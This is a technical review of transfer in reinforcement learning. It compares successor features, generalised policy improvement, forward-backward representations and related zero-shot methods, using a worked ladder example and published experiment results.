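Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up any of 12 objects on the way. Reaching the goal always gave a reward of 1. The objects came in three classes, each with its own reward drawn at random between –1 and 1. A new task with new class rewards began every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks and 5 million steps. One feature per class and one for the goal described the reward exactly, so the agent had only four weights to learn.

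One experiment compared successor features and generalised policy improvement with two other methods. One was Q-learning that started each task with new random weights. The other, probabilistic policy reuse, also kept all its old policies but picked one at the start of each episode, favouring those that had recently scored well. Policy reuse collected about twice as much reward on average as Q-learning, and successor features collected more than twice as much as policy reuse.

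Some of that advantage plausibly comes from choosing among the old policies in each state. An old policy may be good at collecting one class of object in the first room and bad at avoiding another in the next. Policy reuse has to try a policy to find out how well it does on the new task, while the successor-feature agent can calculate this once it has learned the four weights. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the old successor features, because the agent also learned a new set during each task. It also received a signal whenever the task changed and could store any number of policies.

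Another version of the agent learned its features from data that the Q-learner had collected in the first 20 tasks, so it did not need to know the right features in advance. After that, it reached good performance faster than the agent with exact features. The team suggests this may be because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the agent something to predict at every step, whereas the exact features were 0 except at objects and the goal.

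The other experiment used a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target. The agents trained on only 4 of the 12 targets. A DQN received the target's coordinates as an input. The successor-feature agent used the same kind of neural network to predict the arm's future distance from each of the 12 targets. Switching to a new target meant putting all the weight on the distance from that target.

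On the trained targets, the successor-feature agent quickly came close to the best performance. While it trained on one target, it also improved on the others, including the eight it never trained on. It used every step of experience to update the forecasts for all four of its policies, which helps explain this improvement.

The agent had not been trained to reach the eight test targets, but it had learned to predict its distance to them throughout training. This makes the experiment a fair test of whether old policies can serve new rewards within a known set of features, but it doesn't show that the agent could handle a target whose distance wasn't among those features. The features were also informative at every position, because moving closer to a target always reduced a distance. With a reward that appears only at the target, many more of the forecasts would be zero.

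### The forecast belongs to a policy

In the workshop paper *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) trained an agent that kept a single set of successor features instead of a library, and updated that set as its policy changed. They compared it with fitted Q-iteration, which here means Q-learning on batches of recorded steps. Both agents used tables rather than networks, so limits on what a network can represent could not explain any failure.

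The agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. On a single task, the successor-feature agent learned more slowly because it had to learn the rewards before its Q-values were accurate. But it recovered faster when the goal and starting point moved by one cell every 400 episodes. Resetting its successor features at each change removed much of this advantage, so the old features helped it adapt.

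The goal then rotated through the four corners of the grid, moving every 100 episodes, and the agent always started in the opposite corner. Each time the goal moved, both agents went back to fully random actions and gradually reduced the randomness to 10 per cent. The shortest route takes 18 steps. The successor-feature agent averaged 34.50 steps over all episodes, and fitted Q-iteration averaged 99.46.

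Without that reset, the advantage disappeared. When the successor-feature agent took random actions 30 per cent of the time throughout, it learned the route to the first corner but then failed to reach the others within the limit of 200 steps. When the goal returned to a place like the first, the agent succeeded again immediately. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm could not reach the new solution from the old successor features. The ladder with threshold 5 suggests how this can happen. The old policy's forecast contains almost nothing about the new goal, so correct reward weights would barely change the agent's behaviour, and the agent rarely goes where it could learn them.

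Successor features describe what the agent will do later, so they can change even when only the reward changes. Suppose two tasks have the same states and transitions but give different rewards for two of the transitions, so that the best action in a later state differs between the tasks. The successor features of an earlier state then differ too, even though the best action in that state is the same.

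The same thing happens at level 0, the bottom of the ladder. With the threshold at 3, the successor features of climbing from there under the best policy are 0.729 for cashing in at level 3. With the threshold at 5, they are 0.590 for cashing in at level 5. The dynamics and the first move are the same in both cases, but no feature is non-zero in both, so no choice of reward weights can turn the first set of successor features into the second.

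Lehnert and colleagues infer that successor features can only initialise the search for a new best policy, after which the agent must relearn them. This is correct for a single set of successor features, and it explains why their agent needed so much new exploration, but it is too strong for an agent with a library of them. GPI uses each set only to evaluate the policy it describes, and that evaluation remains exact whatever the reward. The agent then gets its new behaviour by comparing the evaluations. If Lehnert and colleagues' agent had stored one policy for each corner of the grid, it could have returned to any corner as soon as it knew where the goal was.

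The library only partly answers the objection. Barreto and colleagues have their agent learn new successor features for each task, which would be unnecessary if the old ones always gave the best policy. GPI improves on the stored policies once, but reaching the best policy for the new reward may take several improvements. On the ladder with threshold 5 and only the old policy stored, the first improvement makes the agent climb from level 4. If it keeps its old action when actions tie, it still stops at level 3. Climbing from level 3 has a positive value (8.10) only after the agent relearns the successor features for this slightly changed policy, and it then climbs to the top.

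Whether old successor features are enough therefore depends on which policies the agent has stored. An agent that has pursued only one goal may have to relearn almost everything when the goal changes, while an agent with varied policies may need only the new reward weights. Borsa and colleagues introduced the universal successor features approximator in 2018 to get this variety without storing every policy separately. This single network takes a description of a policy as an extra input, so it can predict successor features for policies the agent has never stored. Forward-backward representations extend this approach by also learning the features.

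### Making the forecasts more accurate

The guarantees for GPI depend on accurate forecasts, which neural networks don't always learn. The usual temporal-difference update treats its target as fixed, but the target includes the network's own forecast for the next state, so it changes whenever the weights change. The estimates can then oscillate or diverge.

*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi, 2026) also accounts for how the weights affect the target, which makes the update a true gradient step on the squared error in the Bellman equation. This introduces a bias when transitions are random, because the squared error then includes the variance of the target, which the network can reduce by making its forecasts for different next states more alike. Averaging the target over $N$ sampled next states shrinks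 the bias in proportion to $1/N$.

They tested the method on a four-room grid, a two-joint arm and three mazes. After training on all tasks, the agents returned to each one for 10 episodes:

| Environment | Usual update | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, average return | 0.41 | 3.38 |
| Two-joint arm, average return | 38.68 | 71.71 |

In the mazes, the full-gradient agent scored 24 to 39 per cent higher. Its Bellman errors were 5 to 46 times smaller, and its updates took no longer. When the agents' actions sometimes failed at random, averaging over five next states raised the final scores further, by 19 to 30 per cent in the four rooms. In the arm task, averaging required a simulator that could replay the same moment several times.

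These differences are large, but they come from three runs per setting, and all the final tests used rewards the agents had already trained on. The tests show that the new update preserves what the agent learned about earlier tasks. They don't measure performance on unseen rewards, although more accurate forecasts should help there too. Shrirao and colleagues also prove that the method converges under conditions that include random task sampling, shrinking step sizes, bounded network weights and no GPI ties in the limit. The proof doesn't cover the best-scoring version, which learned the tasks one after another with a constant step size. Convergence also doesn't guarantee a small error, because the method can settle at any point where the gradient is zero.

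### When the dynamics change as well

A stored forecast also goes out of date if the dynamics change. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) treats forecasts from old environments as noisy measurements of the forecasts in the new one. It combines these with new data using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The assumed noise should increase with the difference between the environments, so that new data count for more. The paper's bound on the loss adds a term for the difference in transition probabilities.

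In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) describe the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of features, as Barreto and colleagues do for the reward. An agent can then adjust its forecasts to new dynamics by changing a second list of weights. The adjustment is exact only for the next step, because the rest of the forecast still assumes the old dynamics.

Their bound on GPI's loss is the same as the earlier one if the dynamics match. If they don't, it becomes much weaker. One of its extra terms is the largest mismatch in the library multiplied by

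$$\frac{2\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert \mathbf w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

For the ladder with threshold 5 and a discount of 0.9, this factor is 18,000. A mismatch of 0.01, meaning the transition probabilities after an action differ by a total of 1 percentage point, would allow a loss of 180. The term uses the largest mismatch because GPI can choose an action from any policy in the library, so one policy from a very different environment weakens the guarantee for all the others.

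In the experiment, an agent moved around a 3-by-4 grid with a good exit and a bad one. Nikulski and colleagues varied the penalty for each step and the probability that a move went in the intended direction. They trained the agent on four combinations of these settings and tested it on 620, giving it the true weights each time. The agent chose the best action in 93.6 per cent of states, compared with 86.7 per cent for a universal successor features approximator, which could not represent changes in the dynamics. On a grid this small, that is a difference of less than one square on average.

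Measuring value errors alone can be misleading, as a less complete version of their agent shows. This version had trained with varying dynamics but a fixed step cost, and its Q-values were the least accurate of the four agents tested, with an average error of 0.263 compared with 0.131 for the approximator. It still chose the best action more often, in 91.3 per cent of states, because its errors often didn't change which action had the highest value.

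### Several agents with separate libraries

GPI's guarantee assumes that one agent makes all the choices. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) shows that it can fail when each member of a team applies GPI to its own library of policies. Suppose two robots carrying a table have learned to leave together through either the left door or the right door. A new objective rewards the first robot more for going left and the second more for going right. Each robot chooses the door with the higher stored value, but that value was learned when both robots used the same door. They pull in opposite directions, and the team does worse than under either of its old plans.

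Zhao and Li prove that this can happen even if each agent's reward depends only on its own actions. The other agents are part of each agent's environment, so when they switch policies, the dynamics behind that agent's forecasts change. If the whole team switches to one jointly trained policy, the forecasts stay valid and the team does no worse than any policy in its library. But the team cannot give different agents different goals unless a stored joint policy already does so.

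In one test, Zhao and Li used two agents whose policies favoured the same region of a 5-by-5 grid, where they collected resources. Zhao and Li varied the probability that the agents would collide when heading for the same cell. The table shows the team's average return over 40 steps.

| Collision probability | Agents choose separately | Team switches together | Learned coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
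| 0 | 38.77 | 31.52 | 38.44 |
| 0.25 | 29.96 | 31.36 | 31.52 |
| 0.5 | 21.04 | 31.27 | 30.94 |
| 0.75 | 13.67 | 31.15 | 30.71 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 31.24 | 31.18 |

If the agents can't get in each other's way, choosing separately is better than choosing as a team, because each agent can use the part of its library that suits it. As collisions become more likely, choosing separately becomes much worse than choosing as a team. The drop has two causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. Blocked moves make the stored forecasts wrong, and each collision carries a penalty of 2 that the reward features leave out, so no choice of weights can represent the penalty.

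The last column is Zhao and Li's own method. Each agent's forecasts take the other agents' objectives as an input, and a small extra network chooses which library policy each agent should follow. The team trains this network once, over a range of objectives, and doesn't retrain it when the objective changes. The method comes close to the better of the two fixed rules at every collision probability, but it has no proof like the one for switching together.

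## Can one representation serve every reward?

An agent that combines old policies is limited to the forecasts in its library. Another approach, known as zero-shot reinforcement learning, is to train one network in advance on a family of rewards. When the reward changes, the agent gives the network a description of the new reward and acts on the output. The definition in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) excludes fine-tuning, explicit planning and any other substantial computation once the new reward arrives. In the strictest version, the computation needed to find a policy doesn't grow with the number of policies the network has learned.

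### The reward as an input

The simplest method is a universal value function, which Schaul and colleagues proposed in 2015. It adds a description of the goal or reward, $g$, to the usual inputs, so the network computes $Q(s,a,g)$ instead of $Q(s,a)$. The agent trains on many different goals or rewards. It can then switch to a new one immediately, but the accuracy of its value estimates depends on how well the network generalises to a task it has not trained on.

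Suppose the ladder agent has trained on thresholds 3 and 5, the description $g$ is the threshold itself, and the network interpolates linearly. The table shows the values the network computes for threshold 4, with the value of climbing listed before the value of cashing in.

| Level | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 | Halfway between | True values, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 / 10 | 8.10 / 0 | 8.55 / 5 | 9 / 0 |
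| 4 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 9 / 10 |

Interpolation turns a sudden jump in the payout into a gradual slope, so at level 4 the agent climbs when it should stop and earns 5.90 instead of 6.56. The loss is larger if the network extrapolates the same straight lines to threshold 1. The agent then climbs to level 3 and earns 7.29, when it could have earned 9 by stopping at level 1. Neither training task gave a reward at levels 1 or 2, so the network had no evidence in favour of stopping there.

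Whether a task lies between the training tasks also depends on how we describe the tasks. If $g$ is the list of payouts at all six levels, the midpoint between thresholds 3 and 5 has payouts of 5, 5 and 10 at the top three levels. Threshold 4 has payouts of 0, 10 and 10 at those levels, which isn't on the line between the two training tasks.

### Separate inputs for the reward and the policy

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, split the description into two parts. The network takes a policy description $z$ and predicts the successor features $\psi(s,a,z)$ of that policy. The reward weights $\mathbf w$ enter only at the end, through multiplication. The agent then applies GPI to a set $C$ of policy descriptions:

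$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_{z \in C}\; \psi(s,a,z)^\top \mathbf w.$$

A policy is usually described by the reward weights $z$ for which it is optimal, so $z$ and $\mathbf w$ have the same length. During training, the agent samples many values of $z$ and learns each policy's successor features from their Bellman equation. For a new reward, it finds $\mathbf w$ by regression on samples labelled with that reward, as *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes, and needs no further training.

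If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, multiplying by $\mathbf w$ requires no generalisation, however unusual the new weights are. The network has to generalise only over policies, and the choice of $C$ determines how much. If $C$ contains only the new weights, then $z = \mathbf w$ and the method reduces to a universal value function, as *State2vec* (2019) points out. The network must then interpolate or extrapolate to a policy it may never have been trained on. If $C$ contains only training tasks, the network uses only policies it was trained on, but the best policy for the new reward may not be among them. *State2vec* describes this as good generalisation across tasks but with less accurate values.

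On the ladder, the second choice works where interpolation failed. A library containing only the climb-to-the-top policy learned for threshold 5 is enough for every threshold. With threshold 4, for example, the agent stops at level 4 and earns 6.56, the best possible result.

Neither choice helps with a reward that the features cannot express, such as a penalty for climbing when the features describe only where the agent collects reward. Touati and Ollivier (2021) note in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that adding features also has a limit, because covering the task of reaching any given state takes one feature per state, which is infinitely many in a continuous space. They therefore replace the features with a single representation that covers every reward.

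### The successor measure

For a policy $\pi$, the successor measure is the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in any set $X$ of state-action pairs, starting with action $a_0$ in state $s_0$:

$$M^\pi(s_0,a_0,X) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr\big((s_t,a_t) \in X \mid s_0,a_0,\pi\big).$$

With finitely many states, this is a table of discounted visit counts, like Dayan's successor representation but with actions included. In a continuous space the chance of returning to exactly the same state is usually zero, so it is more useful to count time spent in regions. Either way, the value of a policy for any reward is the sum of each pair's reward multiplied by its discounted visits:

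$$Q^\pi_r(s_0,a_0) = \sum_{s,a} M^\pi(s_0,a_0,s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

This needs no assumption about features. But the table has one entry for every pair of state-action pairs and is different for every policy, so it can't be stored directly in large problems.

### How forward-backward representations work

Touati and Ollivier compress the table by writing each entry as an inner product of two lists of $d$ numbers. The forward representation $F(s_0,a_0,z)$ describes where the agent is heading if it follows policy $\pi_z$. The backward representation $B(s,a)$ describes how the agent can get to a pair $(s,a)$, and it is the same for all policies. If $\rho(s,a)$ is how often the pair occurs in the training data, the factorisation is

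$$M^{\pi_z}(s_0,a_0,s,a) = F(s_0,a_0,z)^\top B(s,a)\,\rho(s,a), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

A new reward becomes a task vector, the average of the backward representation weighted by the reward:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big].$$

Substituting the factorisation into the formula for the value gives $Q^{\pi_z}_r = F(s_0,a_0,z)^\top z_r$ for any policy in the family. If the agent sets $z = z_r$, its policy picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, which is that policy's own Q-value. When a policy always takes the best action according to its own Q-values, those Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal. This holds for any bounded reward if the factorisation is exact.

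Training uses recorded transitions without rewards. At each step the agent draws a task vector $z$, a recorded transition from a pair $x = (s,a)$ to a state $s'$, and an unrelated pair $y$ from the data. It picks the next action with $\pi_z$, which gives the next pair $x' = (s', \pi_z(s'))$. Let $m_z(x,y)$ be the inner product of the forward representation of $x$ and the backward representation of $y$. The agent adjusts $F$ and $B$ to reduce

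$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m_z(x,y) - \gamma\,\bar m_z(x',y)\big)^2\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m_z(x,x)\big].$$

The bar marks a prediction from slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target steady. The squared term comes from the Bellman equation, under which the discounted time spent at $y$ from now on should be $\gamma$ times the time spent there from the next step on. If $y$ is the pair the agent is in now, that counts as one more visit, which the last term adds. Every transition therefore provides something to learn from, whereas an agent learning from a sparse reward gets nothing from most of its steps.

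One exact solution for the ladder uses 11 dimensions, one for each state-action pair. Suppose the data contain each pair equally often. For each pair, let $B$ be 11 in that pair's position and 0 elsewhere, and let $F$ hold the discounted visit counts. The task vector $z$ is then the list of rewards. For threshold 3, $z$ has a 10 in the positions for cashing in at levels 3, 4 and 5. $F$ for climbing from level 0 has 0.729 in the position for cashing in at level 3, so the value is 7.29. For threshold 5, the only 10 is at level 5. $F$ also changes, because it takes $z$ as an input, and now has 0.590 at level 5, so the value is 5.90. The single set of successor features in the previous section could not adjust to the new threshold, because its forecast always ended at level 3.

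If the designer knows the reward as a formula, the agent can compute $z_r$ from its old recordings. Otherwise it has to collect rewards, and these samples must follow the same distribution $\rho$ as the training data. Suppose the threshold is 3, but cashing in at level 5 appears twice as often in the labelled samples as every other pair. The payout there then counts double, so the agent climbs to the top and earns 5.90 instead of 7.29. A regression like the one for universal successor features would avoid this, because it corrects for how often each feature occurs.

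Touati and Ollivier also prove a guarantee for imperfect training. If, for every starting pair, the error in $F^\top B$ averages at most $\epsilon$ over the data, the policy loses at most $3\epsilon\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For the ladder, this bound is $300\epsilon$, so the average error must be below about 0.003 to guarantee a loss below 1.

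In experiments on mazes, the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm, the method compared well with agents trained specifically to reach goals. About 100 dimensions were enough for navigation. The errors were mostly local. The agent kept its long-range behaviour but had trouble distinguishing rewards that were close to each other. In the ladder example, such an agent might head for the right part of the ladder but stop one level too soon.

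### Why a small representation misses some rewards

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, examine when an exact factorisation exists. Let $N$ be the number of state-action pairs, and let $P^\pi$ be the $N \times N$ matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to the next under policy $\pi$. Adding up the discounted visits at every step gives

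$$M^\pi = I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}.$$

Because $M^\pi$ is the inverse of a matrix, it has full rank, here $N$, so none of its rows is a linear combination of the others. (Zheng and colleagues multiply $M^\pi$ by $1-\gamma$, which doesn't affect the rank.) The product of an $N \times d$ matrix and a $d \times N$ matrix has rank at most $d$, so an exact factorisation needs $d \ge N$. Touati and Ollivier had already shown that a large enough $d$ of order $N$ is sufficient in a finite problem. In a continuous space $N$ is infinite, so no network with finitely many outputs can be exact.

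If $d$ is smaller than $N$, then $B$ maps at least one non-zero reward function to the task vector 0. The network predicts a value of 0 for every action under that reward. The true optimal values can't all be 0, because the Bellman equation would then make every reward 0 too. Multiplying the reward by a large constant multiplies the error by the same constant, so the error has no upper bound.

For example, suppose a smaller representation has the same $B$ for cashing in at levels 3 and 4. A reward of 10 at level 3 and a penalty of 10 at level 4 then cancel out in the task vector, so the agent predicts 0 everywhere, though it could earn 7.29. With 1,000 in place of 10, it still predicts 0 but could earn 729. Swapping the reward and the penalty also gives a task vector of 0, so the agent follows the same policy in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

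This result is less damaging than "arbitrarily large errors" suggests. The error grows only because the reward does, which is consistent with Touati and Ollivier's guarantee, which also grows with the largest reward. Zheng and colleagues also don't prove that anybody would want to use the missing rewards. A designer who knows which rewards are likely can choose what to leave out. If rewards depend on only part of the state, $B$ can take just that part as its input, and Touati and Ollivier prove that the optimality guarantee still holds for all such rewards. On the ladder, if only cashing in can give a reward, six dimensions are enough instead of eleven. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier used just the agent's position as the input to $B$.

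### Why training may not settle

A large enough $d$ doesn't guarantee that training finds the exact solution. For a fixed policy, each Bellman update multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. Zheng and colleagues show that this convergence proof fails for FB because the policy depends on $F$, so it changes as the estimates change.

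Their counterexample takes a pair $F$ and $B$ and rotates both by the same matrix. The inner products stay the same, so the distance between the original and rotated predictions is 0. But the policy picks the action with the highest $F^\top z$, and rotating $F$ without rotating $z$ can change that action, so the two sets of predictions can differ after one update. An update that always shrank distances could not separate identical predictions, so the standard proof of convergence does not apply. This does not show that FB fails to converge, and Zheng and colleagues leave that question open.

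They looked for the problem in an environment with three states. The agent can stay in the starting state or move to either of the other two, which it can never leave. Each state has three actions, which makes nine state-action pairs. The representation also had nine dimensions, so any remaining error could not come from having too few. They also computed the successor measures exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

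After 100,000 training steps, the mean squared error in the successor measure was still about 0.04, and the policies differed measurably from the optimal ones. Scaling a reward by a positive constant and adding another constant should scale and shift the Q-values in the same way, but the network's Q-values did so only approximately. These errors persisted after changes to the learning rate, the training loss or the form of the network, and they also appeared in a second environment with five states in a ring.

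The way the agent chose actions during training may explain part of the failed consistency test. It chose at random, with higher probabilities for better actions. Doubling the reward makes such a policy favour good actions more strongly, so its values would not scale exactly even if the training were perfect. But Zheng and colleagues tried several degrees of randomness, and FB did not converge to the exact solution under any of them.

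### What one-step FB gives up

Their alternative, one-step FB, keeps the policy fixed during training. $F$ no longer takes $z$ as an input, and the next action in the loss comes from the recorded data instead of the agent's own policy. The network then learns the successor measure of the behaviour that produced the data. For a new reward, the agent computes $z_r$ as before and takes the action with the highest $F(s,a)^\top z_r$. In the three-state environment, all its errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps. These errors aren't directly comparable with FB's, because one-step FB fits a fixed target and FB's target moves during training.

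However, the agent improves on the recorded behaviour only once, as with GPI and a single old policy. Suppose the ladder gives a reward of 1 for cashing in at level 0 and 10 at level 5, and the data come from an agent that flips a coin at each level. That agent rarely reaches the top, so climbing from level 0 is worth only 0.37 under its behaviour. The one-step agent therefore takes the 1, although climbing all the way is worth 5.90. The data cover every state and action, and the forecast is exact, but it is for the coin-flipping policy rather than the best one. With the usual payout threshold at 3 or 5, the one-step agent finds the best policy from the same data.

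Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on ten sets of tasks from two benchmarks. ExORL has simulated robots, with data from an agent that explored without a reward. OGBench has mazes and robot-arm tasks, with data from a noisy expert. The first three rows of the table show total reward out of 1,000, the fourth shows total reward out of 250, and the rest show the percentage of successful attempts. The last column shows the best score among five other zero-shot methods.

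| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | Best of five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving one cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

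One-step FB had the higher average in eight of the ten rows, but only its gains on the quadruped, the cheetah and the Jaco arm were large compared with the variation between runs. It was slightly behind on the walker. Zheng and colleagues give the average gain as 24 per cent in one place and as a factor of 1.4 in another, so the individual scores are a safer guide. On most of the maze and arm tasks, both methods failed in the large majority of attempts, so neither is close to serving every reward.

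### Predicting learned features instead

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) uses successor features again but learns the features too. The agent trains three networks on recorded transitions. One encodes the current state, another encodes the features rewards can depend on, and the third predicts the discounted sum of those future features under each policy. The encoders are separate because controlling a robot requires details such as joint speeds, while its task may depend only on its location in the building. For a new reward, the agent finds the feature weights by regression.

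They tested the method on 65 tasks. Its advantage was clearest when the agent saw only images. On four simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, it averaged 629 out of 1,000 from images, compared with 456 for FB. When the agent received positions and speeds directly, the method averaged 661 and FB 648. On OGBench without images, FB was slightly ahead, with a success rate of 39 per cent against 38.

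These results conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, who tested both methods on three of the same robots a year later, using their own implementations:

| Robot | FB, 2025 test | FB, 2026 test | TD-JEPA, 2025 test | TD-JEPA, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 812 | 400 | 785 | 316 |
| Cheetah | 673 | 271 | 689 | 185 |
| Quadruped | 596 | 246 | 691 | 461 |

The same method scores two or three times as high in one test as in the other, a larger gap than most of those between methods. Bagatella and colleagues passed the state through an extra encoder in every method and found that this improved existing methods on average. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented everything because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on these benchmarks. One-step FB would lose most of its lead on the quadruped if it were compared with the stronger version of FB, unless the same improvements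 also helped one-step FB.

The two teams also differ on whether to predict the recorded behaviour or the agent's own policies. Bagatella and colleagues found that predicting recorded behaviour can work well when the data resemble an expert's, but that predicting the agent's own policies works better on average. Their finding suggests that ordinary FB should do better on data from undirected exploration, yet one-step FB made its largest gains there. The question is still open, and settling it would require comparing both choices with the same well-tuned networks.

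### Which tasks and actions to practise

A network that takes $z$ as an input must be trained on a set of task vectors. Random vectors correspond to random rewards, few of which resemble a task anyone would set. Zheng and colleagues therefore built half of the training vectors from recorded data. Since $z = B(s,a)$ is the task of reaching $(s,a)$, these vectors train the agent to reach state-action pairs that appear in the data. HILP and ICVF, two of the other methods they tested, also take some of their training goals from states that came later in the same recordings.

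Functional Reward Encoding trains on a broader mixture of goal-reaching rewards, rewards that are linear in the state, and rewards generated by random neural networks. An encoder turns a sample of states and their rewards into a task vector, so the agent can accept rewards that no fixed list of features would express. The method still depends on the new reward resembling those in the training mixture.

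Proto Successor Measures does not train on any rewards. It shows that every policy's successor measure can be written as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, where only the weights depend on the policy. Given a new reward, the agent searches for the weights that earn the most reward while keeping every discounted visit count non-negative. Training is more stable because its target doesn't shift as the agent's policy improves, but the agent has to do more computation when the reward changes.

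A different problem arises with actions that the recordings don't contain. The network's estimates for them are guesses, and an agent that always picks the highest value will tend to pick the guesses that are too high. A common correction adds a term that rewards the policy for imitating recorded actions. The policy then maximises

$$F(s,a)^\top z + \lambda \log \pi(a_\beta \mid s,z),$$

where $a$ is the policy's own action, $a_\beta$ is the recorded one and $\lambda$ sets the strength of imitation. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a positive $\lambda$ helped on OGBench, where the recordings came from a noisy expert. On ExORL the best choice was to leave the term out, which raised scores by a factor of about 1.6. Imitating undirected exploration has little value, and the wide variety of recorded actions leaves less room for bad guesses. After a reward change, the correction can also hold the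 agent back, because it discourages actions that were rare under the old behaviour even if the new reward calls for them.

### Using a zero-shot policy as a starting point

If the first policy isn't good enough, the agent can improve it with new experience. This goes beyond the strict definition of zero-shot learning. Touati and Ollivier suggest adding a correction to the predicted values,

$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r + q_\theta(s,a),$$

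where $q_\theta$ starts at 0 and learns from the actual rewards. The agent then begins with its zero-shot policy and isn't permanently bound by the rank of the representation, though they did not need the correction in their own experiments.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned policies for a million steps with TD3, a standard method for continuous actions, on one quadruped task and one robot-arm task. Starting from one-step FB was about 40 per cent more sample-efficient than starting from FB and 2.25 times as efficient as starting from scratch. The fine-tuned agents reached the same final performance as TD3 from scratch, and their performance did not drop when fine-tuning began. Bagatella and colleagues chose image-based tasks on which zero-shot policies fell furthest short. Fine-tuning also beat training from scratch on these tasks, and it often worked with the state encoder frozen. In both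 studies, starting from the zero-shot policy shortened training, and new experience improved performance on rewards the policy had handled poorly.

### Telling the sources of error apart

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the loss of a zero-shot agent into three parts: errors in searching for a policy (for example, when GPI has too few policies to choose from), errors in representing the reward, and errors in forecasting. Universal successor features have no search error, but they have the other two. FB has no separate reward error because it doesn't assume a fixed list of features, so the rewards it can't express appear as errors in the factorisation. On a four-room grid with 104 cells, small enough to compute every error exactly, the methods had similar total errors, but the errors came from different sources.

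In practice, a designer needs to know whether to change the representation, collect more data or collect more labelled rewards. The ladder with threshold 5 can fail for any of these reasons:

| Fault | Example on the ladder | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The network gives levels 4 and 5 the same $B$ | More dimensions, or a $B$ that separates these levels |
| Coverage of the data | The recordings never go past level 3 | New exploration |
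| Estimated reward | The labelled samples don't include level 5 | More labelled samples, or the reward as a formula |

The labelled samples are the easiest to check. If the reward is known, the agent can recompute $z_r$ from all its recordings, and if it then performs well, the samples were the problem. This problem is likely when rewards are rare. An agent that flips a coin at each level reaches the top in one of 32 episodes on average, so 20 labelled episodes have a 53 per cent chance of containing no payout. The task vector is then 0 and doesn't direct the agent to climb. Zheng and colleagues gave their agents 100,000 labelled transitions for each task, and on OGBench they replaced the plain success signal with a less sparse reward. "Zero-shot" in these benchmarks therefore means that the networks need no further training, though the agent may still need a lot of information about the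 reward.

The designer can test the representation by increasing $d$ and retraining on the same data. Zheng and colleagues tried between 25 and 512 dimensions and found no consistent improvement from larger values, even though all were far too small for an exact solution. This suggests that the rank limit wasn't the main cause of failure on those tasks.

Changing the data had a clearer effect. On two ant mazes, recordings of highly suboptimal behaviour lowered the scores of both FB and one-step FB, while recordings with worse coverage of low-reward regions made little difference and sometimes helped. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the suboptimal recordings add noise to the task vector, in which case the lower scores would be partly due to error in the estimated reward. They did not test this by computing the task vector from one set of recordings and training the network on another.

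## Can deep agents with a learned model adapt to a local change of reward?

An agent that has learned a model of its environment could, in principle, replan as soon as it notices a changed reward, without a library of old policies or a network trained for every reward. But three well-known deep agents failed to do this in tests published in 2020 and 2022, although a simple tabular agent with a planner succeeded. In 2023 and 2024, researchers got two of the three to adapt by changing how they store and use old experience. These successes come from small environments, and the evidence on newer agents is indirect.

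### A test from psychology

Psychologists have long tested for planning by changing what an outcome is worth and checking whether behaviour elsewhere changes at once. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and then, in a different cage, an experimenter makes the food unpleasant to it. If the rat presses less as soon as it returns to the lever, it has combined what it knew about the lever with what it just learned about the food. If it keeps pressing, it is probably relying on a stored value for the action.

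In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. An agent with successor features would show the same pattern, because its stored forecasts are valid only for the old dynamics. An agent that plans with an accurate model should adjust to both. Passing a test that changes only the reward therefore doesn't prove that an agent plans with a model, but an agent that fails it is not planning well.

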